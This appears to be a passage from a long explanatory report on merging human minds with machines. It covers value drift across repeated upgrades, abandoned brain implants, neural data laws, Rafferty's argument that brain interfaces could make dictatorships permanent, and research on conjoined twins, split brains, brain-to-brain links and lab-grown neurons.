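The engineer Kevin Warwick expects that having a part-machine brain would change a person's values, an idea reflected in the title of his article *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003). In *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) asks whether someone whose consciousness depends on a part-machine nervous system could hold to traditional human morals, and whether such people would come to see ordinary humans as humans now see cows or chimpanzees.

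Warwick has more practical experience of connecting humans to machines than most people who write about it. Surgeons put an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in his arm, though he had no medical need for it. He used it to sense distances by ultrasound and, from New York, to control a robotic hand in England, feeling through the nerve how hard it was gripping. He doesn't report any change in his morals, and there was little reason to expect one, because the electrodes were a long way from his brain.

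Being partly machine can't by itself produce new values. Chalmers's Dave ends up entirely artificial but would make the same choices as before in every situation, because each new part does what the old one did. New values would have to come from parts that work differently or from new circumstances. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster than their neighbours may lose patience with them. Someone whose thoughts run through a network may start to put the network's interests first. Warwick asks whether it is acceptable for people to become "mere nodes" on an intelligent machine.

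He also says he would be happy with the situation as long as he was a transhuman himself. He probably would be, but his approval would prove little, like that of the overstimulated patient who didn't want his current turned down.

### Handing over one skill after another

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which people hand their skills to unconscious modules. A series of sensible decisions would be enough to bring this about. An architect might hand over arithmetic, then remembering names, then drafting, then deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. Each step makes her more productive, and clients choose her over rivals who still do these things themselves. Once she has handed over everything, the modules produce excellent buildings without anyone consciously experiencing the design work.

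Chalmers's argument against fading consciousness doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when each new part copies the workings of the old one. A calculator gives the same answers as a person doing sums but works differently, and a person who uses it no longer experiences carrying the one. The architect may not notice the loss. If one of her modules handles conversation about how she feels, it may still generate the words "I love my work" when she talks to her friends.

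Most people already leave a good deal to unconscious processes such as digestion, which they have no wish to experience. Most could also hand over bookkeeping without losing anything they value, and keep music and friendship for themselves. The danger is that competition takes away this choice. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Bostrom's concern that humour, love, literature and parenting helped our ancestors succeed but may not help a digital mind.

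How fast competition works depends on whether minds can be copied. Sotala and Valpola point out that if employers could freely copy an uploaded worker, copies of someone 0.1 per cent better than the next best could fill an entire profession. Partly biological people can't copy themselves, so competition would work more slowly. Suppose that those who hand over everything hold 1 per cent of a society's wealth, and that the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grows by 10 per cent a year. They would hold half the society's wealth after about 48 years.

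Bostrom's scenario would not happen if consciousness has a useful function that no unfeeling module can match, because competition would then favour people who stayed conscious. Nobody knows whether consciousness has such a function.

### A hundred small losses

Suppose someone accepts 100 upgrades, each of which keeps 99 per cent of what they cared about just before it. If the losses accumulate, about 37 per cent of their original values remain at the end (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

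Whether a check before each upgrade would prevent this depends on what the check compares. In the table, one rule requires each new version to keep at least 99 per cent of the previous version's values, and the other requires it to keep at least 90 per cent of the original's.

| Upgrades | Original values left | Check against the previous version | Check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Pass | Pass |
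| 10 | 90.4% | Pass | Pass |
| 11 | 89.5% | Pass | Fail |
| 69 | 50% | Pass | Fail |
| 100 | 37% | Pass | Fail |

The rule that sounds looser stops the process at the eleventh upgrade, while the one that sounds stricter never stops it. All 100 upgrades would pass the looser-sounding rule only if each lost no more than about 0.1 per cent.

If Dave remains the same person after each step, he is still the same person after a hundred, but small changes in his values can add up. Dave could therefore be the same man at the end, by Chalmers's argument, and yet want very little of what he wanted at the start. Chalmers's condition for surviving enhancement wouldn't rule this out, because it requires only continuity with the previous stage.

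The figure of 37 per cent depends on which values each upgrade affects. If every upgrade disturbs the same fragile 1 per cent, the person keeps the other 99 per cent, but if each one removes a different 1 per cent of the original values, none are left after 100 upgrades. Values also differ in importance, so a mind that kept 99 of its 100 values would still be dangerous if the one it lost was its dislike of causing pain.

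Checking against the original requires somebody to preserve the original's views, which is easiest for uploads. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an upload could try a change on a copy and restore the copy if the change went wrong. It could also keep one copy unaltered and ask it to judge the changes. But the unaltered copy would know less than the version it was judging and might reject real moral progress. A slaveholder's original values, for example, would be a poor standard for judging his reformed self. A sensible compromise would be to protect a short list of core values, such as honesty and concern for others, and let the rest change.

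### People change anyway

Few people at sixty want what they wanted at fifteen, and hardly anyone considers this a disaster. Chalmers similarly says that if people survive many years of normal change, they could survive gradual uploading. Sotala and Yampolskiy, citing the economist Robin Hanson, say that later generations have often had different values from earlier ones, so it might not matter if uploads enjoyed different things from us.

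Change isn't always a loss. Many teenagers would be pleased to learn that they will become more patient, so that change isn't value drift. Ordinary change is also less worrying because people mostly change through experience and argument, among friends who can object.

Human values change within limits, and those limits come largely from the brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how hard it is to push people outside them. Most members of cults eventually leave, and large attempts at social engineering have met widespread resistance even under ruthless dictators. Every new generation also starts with the same kind of brain as the last. Merging with machines would alter the brain that has kept people's values within these limits.

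Ordinary change in a person's values is also slow, and it ends when they die. Someone who kept 99 per cent of their values each year from the age of twenty to eighty would still have 55 per cent of them. If they instead lost 1 per cent with each monthly upgrade, they would have 37 per cent left after a little over eight years and less than a tenth of 1 per cent after sixty. So the comparison with a normal lifetime works fairly well for a brain-like extension that takes years to grow in beside a healthy brain, but badly for a program that its maker updates every month.

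## Who controls an implant: withdrawn devices, neural data law and state power

Even if a company can update an implant every month, it may stop doing so. When Second Sight withdrew its artificial-vision system, it left several hundred people with implants that nobody would repair. When NeuroVista ran out of money, a woman lost a seizure-warning device that she had come to regard as part of herself. Neither company meant any harm, and both implants were less ambitious than one that would merge a mind with a machine.

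### An implant that nobody will repair

Second Sight's Argus II uses a camera mounted on glasses. A small processor turns the picture into signals for electrodes on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the user sees patches of light and dark. In an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted by Science Friday, Barbara Campbell recalls her implant failing after four years. She was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard a few beeps and the patches vanished.

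Second Sight began phasing out the Argus II in 2019, and money troubles nearly destroyed the company soon afterwards. More than 350 people had received the implant, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. One of them, Ross Doerr, said the company didn't contact any of its patients when it got into difficulty. Patient Safety Learning quotes him as saying they were "figuratively and literally" in the dark.

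Nobody switched the implants off, so those that still worked could keep working. But there would be no more upgrades, and a single broken wire could now permanently end someone's artificial sight. An implant that has stopped working can also complicate an MRI scan, and removing it requires another operation.

Users owned their Argus II implants, but the company had the designs, the source code and the engineers who understood them. Ownership was of little use without these, because no other firm knew how to service the device. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Anders Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people.

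Part of the difficulty is cost. Suppose that supporting an implant takes five engineers, each paid $200,000 a year, for twenty years. That comes to $20 million, or about $57,000 per user if there are 350 users and $570 if there are 35,000. The first people to merge would be a small group with an unusual device, so support would cost the most per person for them. If the device's maker failed, they would lose some of the intelligence they needed to deal with the problem.

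### Consent to removal

NeuroVista's implant only read from the brain. Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, a program estimated the risk of a seizure, and a hand-held unit showed the result. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lived happily with hers for three years. In 2013 her neurologist told her that the company had closed and the device would have to come out, according to the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

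She is Patient 6 in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a study of the same trial. She said the device was "like an alien at first", but later "it was me, it became me". She slept better and could make decisions without worrying about what might happen. Patient 3 was at the opposite end of the researchers' scale, so the same implant can affect people very differently.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews with one participant over six years. She had felt more capable with the implant, and its removal left her with lasting trauma. The researchers think removing it may have violated her rights. Frederic Gilbert had earlier criticised exaggerated claims about personality change from deep brain stimulation, so he was not an obvious person to reach this conclusion. Still, this is a single case. Her seizures also became unpredictable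 again, and interviews can't easily separate the effect of that change from the effect of losing a part of herself.

The case also shows that an implant can become part of someone's life without stimulating the brain. Leggett received its warnings through her senses, as she might have from a phone. A merge limited to reading brain activity would protect users from unwanted stimulation, but they could still come to depend on the implant and lose it.

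People who join such trials may sign a form agreeing to have the device removed when the study ends. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) distinguishes whether a patient understood and freely accepted those terms at the start from whether the terms still have moral authority once she has lived with the device and knows what losing it would mean. Her consent could have been valid when she gave it and no longer have that authority.

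Zhao and Lin's argument applies when the device connects directly to the brain, the person depends on it and experiences it as part of how they act, and removing it would take away some of their ability to act. They don't think every life-changing treatment cancels earlier promises, since serious illness and childbirth change people too.

This argument is harder to apply when the device also stimulates the brain, because the device might have caused the patient's wish to keep it. That may have happened with the overstimulated patient who didn't want his current turned down. It was hardly a concern with Leggett's implant, which couldn't stimulate her brain.

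*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* makes a bolder case based on the extended mind thesis, the philosophical view that objects outside the brain can be part of a person's mind. It suggests that if the thesis is true, the right that protects a mind from interference might also protect an implant. In the case of the woman whose stimulator detected and treated her depression, reprogramming the device without permission would then be closer to an assault than to a breach of contract. But a right against interference doesn't oblige anyone to pay for repairs, and NeuroVista had no money left to pay for them.

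Bankruptcy is probably a rare reason for removing an implant. In *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 publications. Of these, 83 reported removals for medical complications (most often infection), 44 for faulty hardware and 26 for lack of benefit. But only seven concerned brain-computer interfaces, so the review can't show how common cases like Leggett's will become.

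Patients and doctors may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman whose stimulator did nothing for her OCD but made her much happier. She asked to keep the stimulation on. The report of her case doesn't include her doctors' decision.

### Who can reach a connected implant

Second Sight and NeuroVista each had most of the control over its devices. A more capable implant, connected to the internet and using an AI system to interpret its signals, would give more parties some control.

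| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Maker | Stop repairs, or change the software |
| Cloud service | Cut the user off, or keep their recordings |
| AI supplier | Replace the model that interprets the signals |
| Clinician | Limit the stimulation, or advise removal |
| Insurer | Refuse to pay for a battery or a replacement |
| State | Demand recordings, or ban or require the device |
| Intruder | Use a security flaw to read data or change settings |

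The user needs all seven to behave well for as long as the implant lasts. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of failing the user, the chance of at least one failure in twenty years would be about 76 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰).

In practice these positions wouldn't be independent. A bankrupt maker stops fixing security flaws, which helps intruders. A government that wants someone's recordings can get them without touching the implant by ordering the company to hand them over. One firm may also hold several of these positions. OpenAI, which has invested in Merge Labs, would do so if it also supplied the models.

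The AI supplier would have a kind of power that NeuroVista never had, because it could retire the AI model while the implant kept working perfectly. AI companies regularly replace their models, usually with better ones. A merged person might spend two years learning to think with a model and then lose it, much as Leggett lost something she had thought with. This could happen again every couple of years.

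### What the law covers

*Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), a paper from MIT, lists three things that intrusive sensing and stimulation threaten: mental privacy, cognitive liberty (the freedom to decide what happens to your own mind) and psychological continuity (remaining recognisably the same person over time). Most of the laws that deal specifically with neural technology protect mental privacy.

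| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Chile's Emotiv judgment | Decided in 2023 | Yes | No |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in 2025, not binding | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy laws of Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana | Passed in 2024 and 2025 | Yes | No |
| Vermont's neurological rights act | Signed in May 2026 | Yes | Yes |
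| Vermont's privacy act | Takes effect in 2028 | Yes | No |
| California's workplace law | Signed in September 2026 | Yes | No |
| US MIND Act | Proposed | Yes | Only indirectly |
| China's research guidelines | Issued from 2024 to 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Where the answer here is "No", companies still face limits on brain stimulation, because medical regulators such as the FDA check whether an implant is safe and works. But a stimulator can meet those medical standards and still change what its user wants.

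Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law give special protection to brain activity and information from it. Because the amendment protects brain activity itself, it covers stimulation as well as recording. It left the detailed rules to later legislation.

The first big case involved a headset that recorded brain activity through the scalp. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought one from the American company Emotiv, which stored his recordings on its cloud and didn't let him export them without a paid account. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the product. Deletion suited Girardi, who could take the headset off, but it would be a poor remedy for someone whose implant was trained on the recordings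 to interpret their brain activity.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Zhao and Lin, it was the first of its kind and aims to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty. It covers devices that record from the nervous system or alter it. The recommendation is not legally binding on governments.

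In the United States, the states have acted first to regulate neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counts five state laws in two years, starting with Colorado's in 2024. At the time of the article, Delaware's legislature had passed a sixth, but the governor had not yet signed it. The law firm Alston & Bird says the first four states' laws deal with the collection, use and disclosure of neural data, so they would not cover a company that stimulated someone's brain without recording anything.

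Vermont has gone further. Vermont Legislature's *No. 101* (2026) gives people a right to protection from "unauthorized access to or manipulation of an individual's brain activity". It also gives them a right to change their minds about neurotechnology, which might help a patient who had agreed to have an implant removed but then wanted to keep it. However, another law firm, Downs Rachlin Martin, calls the act a "statement of neurological rights" in *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, and the usefulness of such a statement depends on how it can be enforced.

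An earlier Vermont bill shows why it is hard to write precise rules about brain stimulation. *H.366* defined "consciousness bypass" as using electrical or optical stimuli to manipulate someone's brain activity without their conscious awareness. This definition also covers a closed-loop stimulator that corrects a patient's mood before she notices anything wrong. A ban would have to distinguish such treatment from covert manipulation by what the patient had agreed to beforehand.

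Vermont's separate privacy act applies to companies that process neural data from at least 3,000 consumers, regardless of the companies' revenue. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) notes that the act exempts health information covered by federal law, so companies that supply their devices through the health system might fall outside it. The owner of a headband could then have more protection under the act than a patient with an implant, although federal health rules would also protect the patient.

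A new California law restricts employers' use of AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In August, Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) reported that the bill allowed employers to collect brain data for safety, an exception that could be broad. The same article mentions a Chinese power company that has reportedly sent workers home, or removed them from critical posts, when sensors in their hats gave a warning.

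No comprehensive federal privacy law fills the gaps. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data but has no direct power over medical devices, which the FDA regulates. An implant that is also an AI service would fall partly under each agency's authority.

Three Democratic senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act) in September 2025. It would have the FTC study neural data and report within a year. According to Inside Privacy, it would also require the White House's science office to issue guidance on federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology. Like the state laws, the bill defines neural data as data obtained by measuring the nervous system, but its findings also address influence. U.S. Congress' *S. 2925* (2025) warns that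 companies can use such data to "shape individual behavior, emotional states, and decision making". The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

Privacy laws also tend to rely on the user's choices, such as agreeing to share data or opting out. This works badly for implants that can alter brain activity as well as record it. If an implant can make someone more trusting, its maker could get that person to agree willingly to almost any terms.

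China both regulates and promotes implants. Zhao and Lin describe three sets of ethical guidelines, issued in 2024, July 2025 and January 2026. The 2025 set covers research that alters brain activity and the collection of neural data. The 15th Five-Year Plan makes brain-computer interfaces a strategic industry, and the government is coordinating regulation, clinical use and payment for treatment. Patients may get implants sooner as a result. But the guidelines apply to research, and Zhao and Lin find a gap in how the guidelines deal with removing a device that has become part of its user.

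### Rafferty's argument about permanent dictatorship

All of these laws depend on a government that wants to protect people's minds. In the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Jack Rafferty (2021) argues that brain interfaces could make dictatorship permanent if a government used them to control people's minds.

Dictators are often in danger from people who hide their doubts. Cameras and phone records show what someone does, but a careful official can plot a coup for years without revealing it. An interface that read attitudes would expose the official's doubts before the plot began.

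If an implant could also write to the brain, a program could detect a hostile thought and immediately punish it with pain or fear, until people stopped having such thoughts. It could also prevent dissent from forming by suppressing anger at the government or producing affection for it. The state could turn captured rebels into loyal citizens and use them to find their friends. To suppress dissent, a government with this technology "need only turn up the dial", Rafferty writes, whereas violent crackdowns sometimes provoke the uprisings that bring dictators down.

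Earlier writers, including the economist Bryan Caplan, thought that a totalitarian state would be secure only if it ruled the whole world, because otherwise its subjects would see that people elsewhere lived better. Rafferty thinks interfaces remove this condition, since the state could use them to stop its people from being tempted by life elsewhere. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion. A dictatorship could then last forever in one country, while democracies elsewhere would still occasionally collapse, and none that collapsed would recover.

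The argument holds even if some dictatorships still become free. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of free countries become dictatorships and 2 per cent of dictatorships become free. In the long run, two-thirds of countries are free. If interfaces cut the rate at which dictatorships become free to 0.1 per cent, the free share eventually falls to 9 per cent. If they cut it to zero, eventually no free countries remain, though starting from two-thirds, about a quarter of countries would still be free after a century.

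The journal article gives no probabilities, but an earlier version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), multiplies five estimates for the next hundred years.

| Step | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable interfaces exist and become popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some country uses them to control its people | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
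| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Rafferty compares these totals with about 0.5 per cent per century, a figure derived from Caplan's estimate for lasting global totalitarianism. He is only moderately confident that his own figures are right to within a factor of ten.

The first estimate has the weakest support. Rafferty relies partly on a 2011 survey in which 86 per cent of researchers expected interfaces for healthy people to be on sale within ten years. Headsets like Emotiv's did go on sale, but they read the brain poorly and cannot write to it. His scenario requires a large part of the population to have cheap, precise devices that do both. If the chance of that is 10 per cent instead of 70, the cautious total falls to about 0.12 per cent.

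A dictator with a loyal army might not need to control anyone else's thoughts, which weakens the objection that nearly everyone would need a device. In a country of 50 million people, a thousand surgeons doing 200 operations a year each would take fifty years to give implants to a fifth of the population. But in one year they could operate on 200,000 soldiers, police and senior officials, who are the people who carry out coups and put down uprisings.

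Reading an unwilling mind is a more serious technical problem. Today's decoders learn from users who want them to work. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin found that volunteers could defeat a language decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Rafferty expects interfaces to detect dissent "without fail", but even a very good detector would wrongly accuse many people. If 100,000 people in a population of 10 million were disloyal, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time would catch 95,000 of them and also accuse 495,000 loyal citizens. Punishing everyone accused could create new opposition to the dictator.

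Stimulation is also still crude. Altering people's moods might be enough to punish them or keep them passive, but nobody has used stimulation to produce lasting loyalty to a particular ruler. That would require understanding how each person's brain represents the ruler.

Merging would remove most of these obstacles. If everyone who wanted to merge could do so, as Musk hopes, most people might choose to carry a suitable device, and years of daily use would have trained it to read them. A future dictator would then only have to take over the network. In the 2020 post, Rafferty, like niplav, finds no clear way that merging would make AI safer. He thinks it unwise to create this threat to humanity's future for only a chance of protection from AI.

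### Keeping control with the user

If a state controlled its people through implants, Rafferty suggests, rebels could disable the devices with a strong electromagnetic pulse or hack them and shut them down. Either method might free people, but it could also kill some of them. Vooijs and colleagues cite Parkinson's patients who nearly died after losing their stimulators. Other attackers could also exploit any security flaw that let rebels into the implants.

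Limiting other people's control from the start would be better, and open standards are one way to do it. They let a user replace a part or change suppliers without replacing the whole device. Makers of heart pacemakers agreed on a common connector decades ago, so surgeons can attach one company's pulse generator to another company's lead. Hobbyists and researchers can already buy headsets with open designs. A merge would also need a standard for what the device had learned about its user, so that the user could take that information to another company. Companies would find this standard far harder to agree on than one for a connector.

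Processing the signals locally, on the implant or on a computer the user owns, would reduce the power of cloud services and leave fewer places from which anyone could demand or steal recordings. Developers already do some local processing for practical reasons. Neuralink's decoder runs on a laptop or phone, and a closed-loop stimulator can adjust itself without a connection. Kurzweil's plan rules out relying on local processing, because the extra capacity would be in the cloud. With other designs, someone who insisted on local processing would probably have a weaker AI than their competitors.

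A duty to keep supporting implants would most directly address what happened to Second Sight's users. Makers could pay into a fund for each device implanted, and leave their designs and source code with a third party that would release them if the company failed. Businesses commonly use such escrow arrangements for software they depend on. The neural data laws mainly cover privacy and consent and would do little to keep an abandoned implant running.

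Zhao and Lin propose that researchers ask participants at regular intervals whether they still agree to removal, and that an ethics committee keep reviewing each case while the implant is in place. They would also let participants leave a study and stop providing data without giving up the device, though this would only work if somebody had paid for its support.

Many people with deep brain stimulators already carry a controller that lets them turn the current off or adjust it within limits set by a clinician. A person merged with a machine would need a similar controller that no software update could disable, and would have to use it from time to time while they could still bear to be disconnected.

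Another idea is to develop protective neurotechnology before the dangerous kinds. Supporters have proposed pooling patents and funding companies to do this, but few projects have it as their stated aim. Rafferty suggests promoting good consumer devices that read the brain from outside the skull, which might satisfy people who would otherwise want an implant. Companies are already developing such headbands and wristbands for commercial reasons. Rafferty admits that these devices could instead make people want implants more, by showing them what is possible.

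## Joining brains to other brains and to lab-grown neurons

A merge could also join a mind to another person's brain or to neurons grown in a laboratory. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born with connected brains in 2006, seem to share sensations while still wanting different things. Laboratory neurons keep rewiring themselves after surgeons implant them, while the electronics wear out and companies replace the programs, so a fault in a mind made of all three could become impossible to undo.

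### The Hogan twins

The twins' skulls are fused, and a thin band of tissue appears to link their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from nearly all the senses. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes a test their neurosurgeon did when the girls were two. He covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. Krista's brain responded strongly, apparently in the region that handles vision. The test also worked with the twins' roles reversed.

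*A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects later reports, mostly from television documentaries. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can describe what either of Krista's eyes sees, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's. Each can tell where somebody is touching the other. Tatiana can move one of Krista's arms, and Krista can move one of Tatiana's legs. Their mother says that when one gets angry, so does the other.

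None of this stops them from disagreeing. At a restaurant when they were four, Krista bit into a piece of chicken and Tatiana, who hadn't touched it, complained that it was "too yucky". Krista liked it and tried to push it into her sister's mouth, and both ended up in tears. When they fought, each would hit the other and then put a hand to her own cheek. Altman hoped that merging would create a single team whose members cared about each other. The twins are very fond of each other, but feeling each other's pain didn't prevent fights. (Few four-year-olds would do better.)

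The twins are famous, but the evidence about them is weak. The neurosurgeon never published the strobe test, and in 2020 there was still no thorough scientific report on the twins. Accounts of even the best-known anecdote conflict: Dominus reports that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana can't stand it, while Cochrane reports the reverse. A neuroscientist who spoke to Dominus suggested that one twin might pick up tiny movements of the other's body and guess the rest.

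Cochrane proposes a test of the twins' claim that they talk to each other in their heads. They would silently agree on a number between one and a thousand, then say it aloud at the same time. Two people guessing independently would match about once in a thousand attempts.

Even if the link carries everything the family describes, the twins might each have a separate copy of a sensation, or they might both have the same one. Cochrane thinks they probably have some of the same experiences, rather than copies, because the brain produces each part of an experience in a particular place, and both girls may have access to that place. He considers a single, fully unified consciousness unlikely. One twin can be asleep while the other is awake, and Krista once said that she felt her sister's fall from a sledge but that it didn't hurt her.

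Each twin has kept her own tastes and temper despite a lifetime of signals from her sister, which is mildly reassuring about whether people's values would survive merging. But the twins' connection is narrow and joins structures that mainly relay sensations. It also formed before birth, as Vinge thought an artificial one might have to. A wide link between the parts of two adult brains that make plans could have quite different effects.

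### One brain cut in two

Surgeons have done the reverse to some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews what happened to these patients.

Each hemisphere receives visual input only from the opposite side of the visual field, and the left one usually controls speech. When researchers showed patients an object on the left, the patients said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the correct object with their left hand. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but he had no idea why. When a digit was shown to his right hemisphere, he guessed it aloud and pointed up or down with his left hand until he got it right.

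Joe may have had only one mind, which knew the digit all along and needed help to say it. Split-brain patients also behave quite normally in daily life and report feeling unchanged. They can detect a flash anywhere in view and report its position with either hand or in words. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet show whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

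Theories of consciousness also disagree about whether split-brain surgery leaves one conscious mind or two. *An information integration theory of consciousness* holds that each hemisphere has its own private experience afterwards, because the two exchange so little information. *Visual integration across fixation* favours a single mind. The patient in that study no longer combined information from the two sides automatically, but could still do so deliberately.

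In a better experiment, researchers might ask a patient to choose freely among four options and imagine an activity that stands for the chosen one. They would then use a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent minds choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time, and ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts. However, two hemispheres that have shared a life might share habits of choosing, so agreement would be weaker evidence of one mind than disagreement would be of two.

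Newer findings suggest that a unified mind may need only a small part of the connection between its hemispheres. One surgeon had meant to cut a patient's whole corpus callosum but stopped because of a problem with an artery, leaving about a centimetre at the back. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that scans six years later showed the man's hemispheres fully synchronised, although researchers had expected a largely disconnected brain. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, also found no sign of disconnection in tests of vision, touch, spatial ability and language. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, report that only patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely showed widespread disruption.

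This means a link between a brain and something else may not have to be complete, but it would still have to be large. If the fibres are spread evenly along a bundle about 10 centimetres long, the last centimetre holds about 25 million of them, roughly 24,000 times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. The man's hemispheres had also worked together all his life before the operation, so his brain only had to find new routes between parts that could already use each other's signals.

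The number of connections can't fully explain unity. A split-brain patient's hemispheres remain connected through deeper structures, and the Hogan twins' brains are also connected through a deep structure, yet the patient acts as one person and the twins act as two. Having one body or two may matter as much as the connections.

### Three people playing one game

Researchers have connected healthy people's brains without surgery. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) had groups of three play a game like Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block needed turning to fit the gap below. The receiver controlled the block but couldn't see the gap.

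A sender who wanted the block turned looked at a light flashing 17 times a second, and one who didn't looked at a light flashing 15 times a second. The sender's brain activity followed the flashes, and scalp electrodes picked up the rhythm. A computer then sent the answer to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. The coil's pulse made the receiver see a flash only if the answer was "turn". The receiver answered using the same kind of lights, and the senders then had one chance to correct a mistake.

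Five groups played 16 rounds each and got an average of 13 right, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The software made one sender in each group give the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 rounds, and receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

The link carried very little information. Each message was one bit, but because of errors the reliable sender's messages conveyed only about a third of a bit each. With two messages per round, that sender conveyed about 11 bits in a session, roughly what an expert typist produces in a second. The unreliable sender's messages appeared to convey about 0.05 bits each, but the team estimated that the small sample could inflate such figures by nearly that much, so these messages may have conveyed nothing.

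The receivers' learning is more interesting because it bears on niplav's worry that brains have no defence against bad signals that reach them directly. These receivers did discount a bad source, but they saw each message as a flash of light and knew what the flash meant and when each sender's turn came. In a close merge, receivers might have no such clues to a message's source.

Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which another team linked several rats' brains with implanted electrodes. Together the rats solved simple computing problems, including a weather forecast based on data from a local airport. The rats did not know that they were forecasting the weather or working together. A person could in principle also contribute to a joint mind without knowing what that mind was doing.

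Larger networks are still only ideas. In May 2026, *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* described an "Internet of Brains" as a theory that future wireless networks might make practical.

### Minds that coalesce

Sotala and Valpola think that linked brains could do far more than pass messages. They argue that if cutting the corpus callosum turns one mind into two, connecting two brains with millions of artificial fibres might turn two minds into one, which they call *coalescence*. Split-brain researchers disagree about whether the cut creates two minds, but linked brains could share a great deal even without becoming a single mind.

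One benefit of joining two people's brains would be finding connections that neither person knows to look for. Suppose a problem in economics resembles one in physics, but only somebody who understands both would notice. An economist and a physicist could talk for years without mentioning the right facts, because neither knows which facts the other needs. A mind formed by joining their brains would have both sets of knowledge and might see the connection at once.

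Trust would be another benefit. People working towards a common goal are often tempted to let others do the work, and allies can betray each other, but two minds that had become one couldn't do either. Sotala and Valpola suggest that even minds with different aims might coalesce as a kind of treaty. For example, someone devoted to Finland's economy and someone devoted to Sweden's could form a mind that promoted both.

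They predict that these benefits might let coalesced minds outperform separate ones. People who care about remaining themselves would refuse to coalesce, so the advantage would go to people indifferent to their own identity. Over time, most of humanity could consist of minds that don't care where one person ends and another begins. The effect would be strongest among uploads, which can be copied.

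Competition could then favor some aims over others. A mind that only wants to make more copies of itself has more options than one that also insists on protecting a particular landmark, so it would tend to win. Even if everyone coalesced voluntarily and for good reasons, the world could end up with aims that none of them had wanted. Shulman describes a related danger in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, where uploads become willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. He thinks such groups could override human values, but could also make it easier to solve problems that require worldwide cooperation.

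The claim that coalesced minds would perform better is the weak step in the argument. Sotala and Valpola themselves expect two directly connected brains to have only one conscious train of thought, since a brain doesn't seem able to support several. If so, a firm that connected two engineers would have one very well-informed engineer instead of two. An exocortex between the brains might keep several trains of thought going, but nobody has built one. A separate AI that has studied both economics and physics could also find the connection between them, without anyone giving up their identity.

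Coalescing could go wrong in other ways. Two communists might discover after joining that they disagree, because one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could create a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. The combined mind might also develop preferences that neither person had, which would be value drift even if both had kept all their memories. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether the two could separate again without serious damage.

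### Neurons in a dish

Using lab-grown neurons avoids the problem of a second person with plans of their own. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that DishBrain, their system of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons in a dish, had learned to play the video game Pong.

The neurons grew on a chip covered in electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to indicate where the ball was, and the cells' activity in other areas moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a predictable signal. When it missed, they received several seconds of random stimulation. Rallies became longer within five minutes of play, but not when the researchers withheld this feedback. The team proposed that neurons change their activity to make their input easier to predict.

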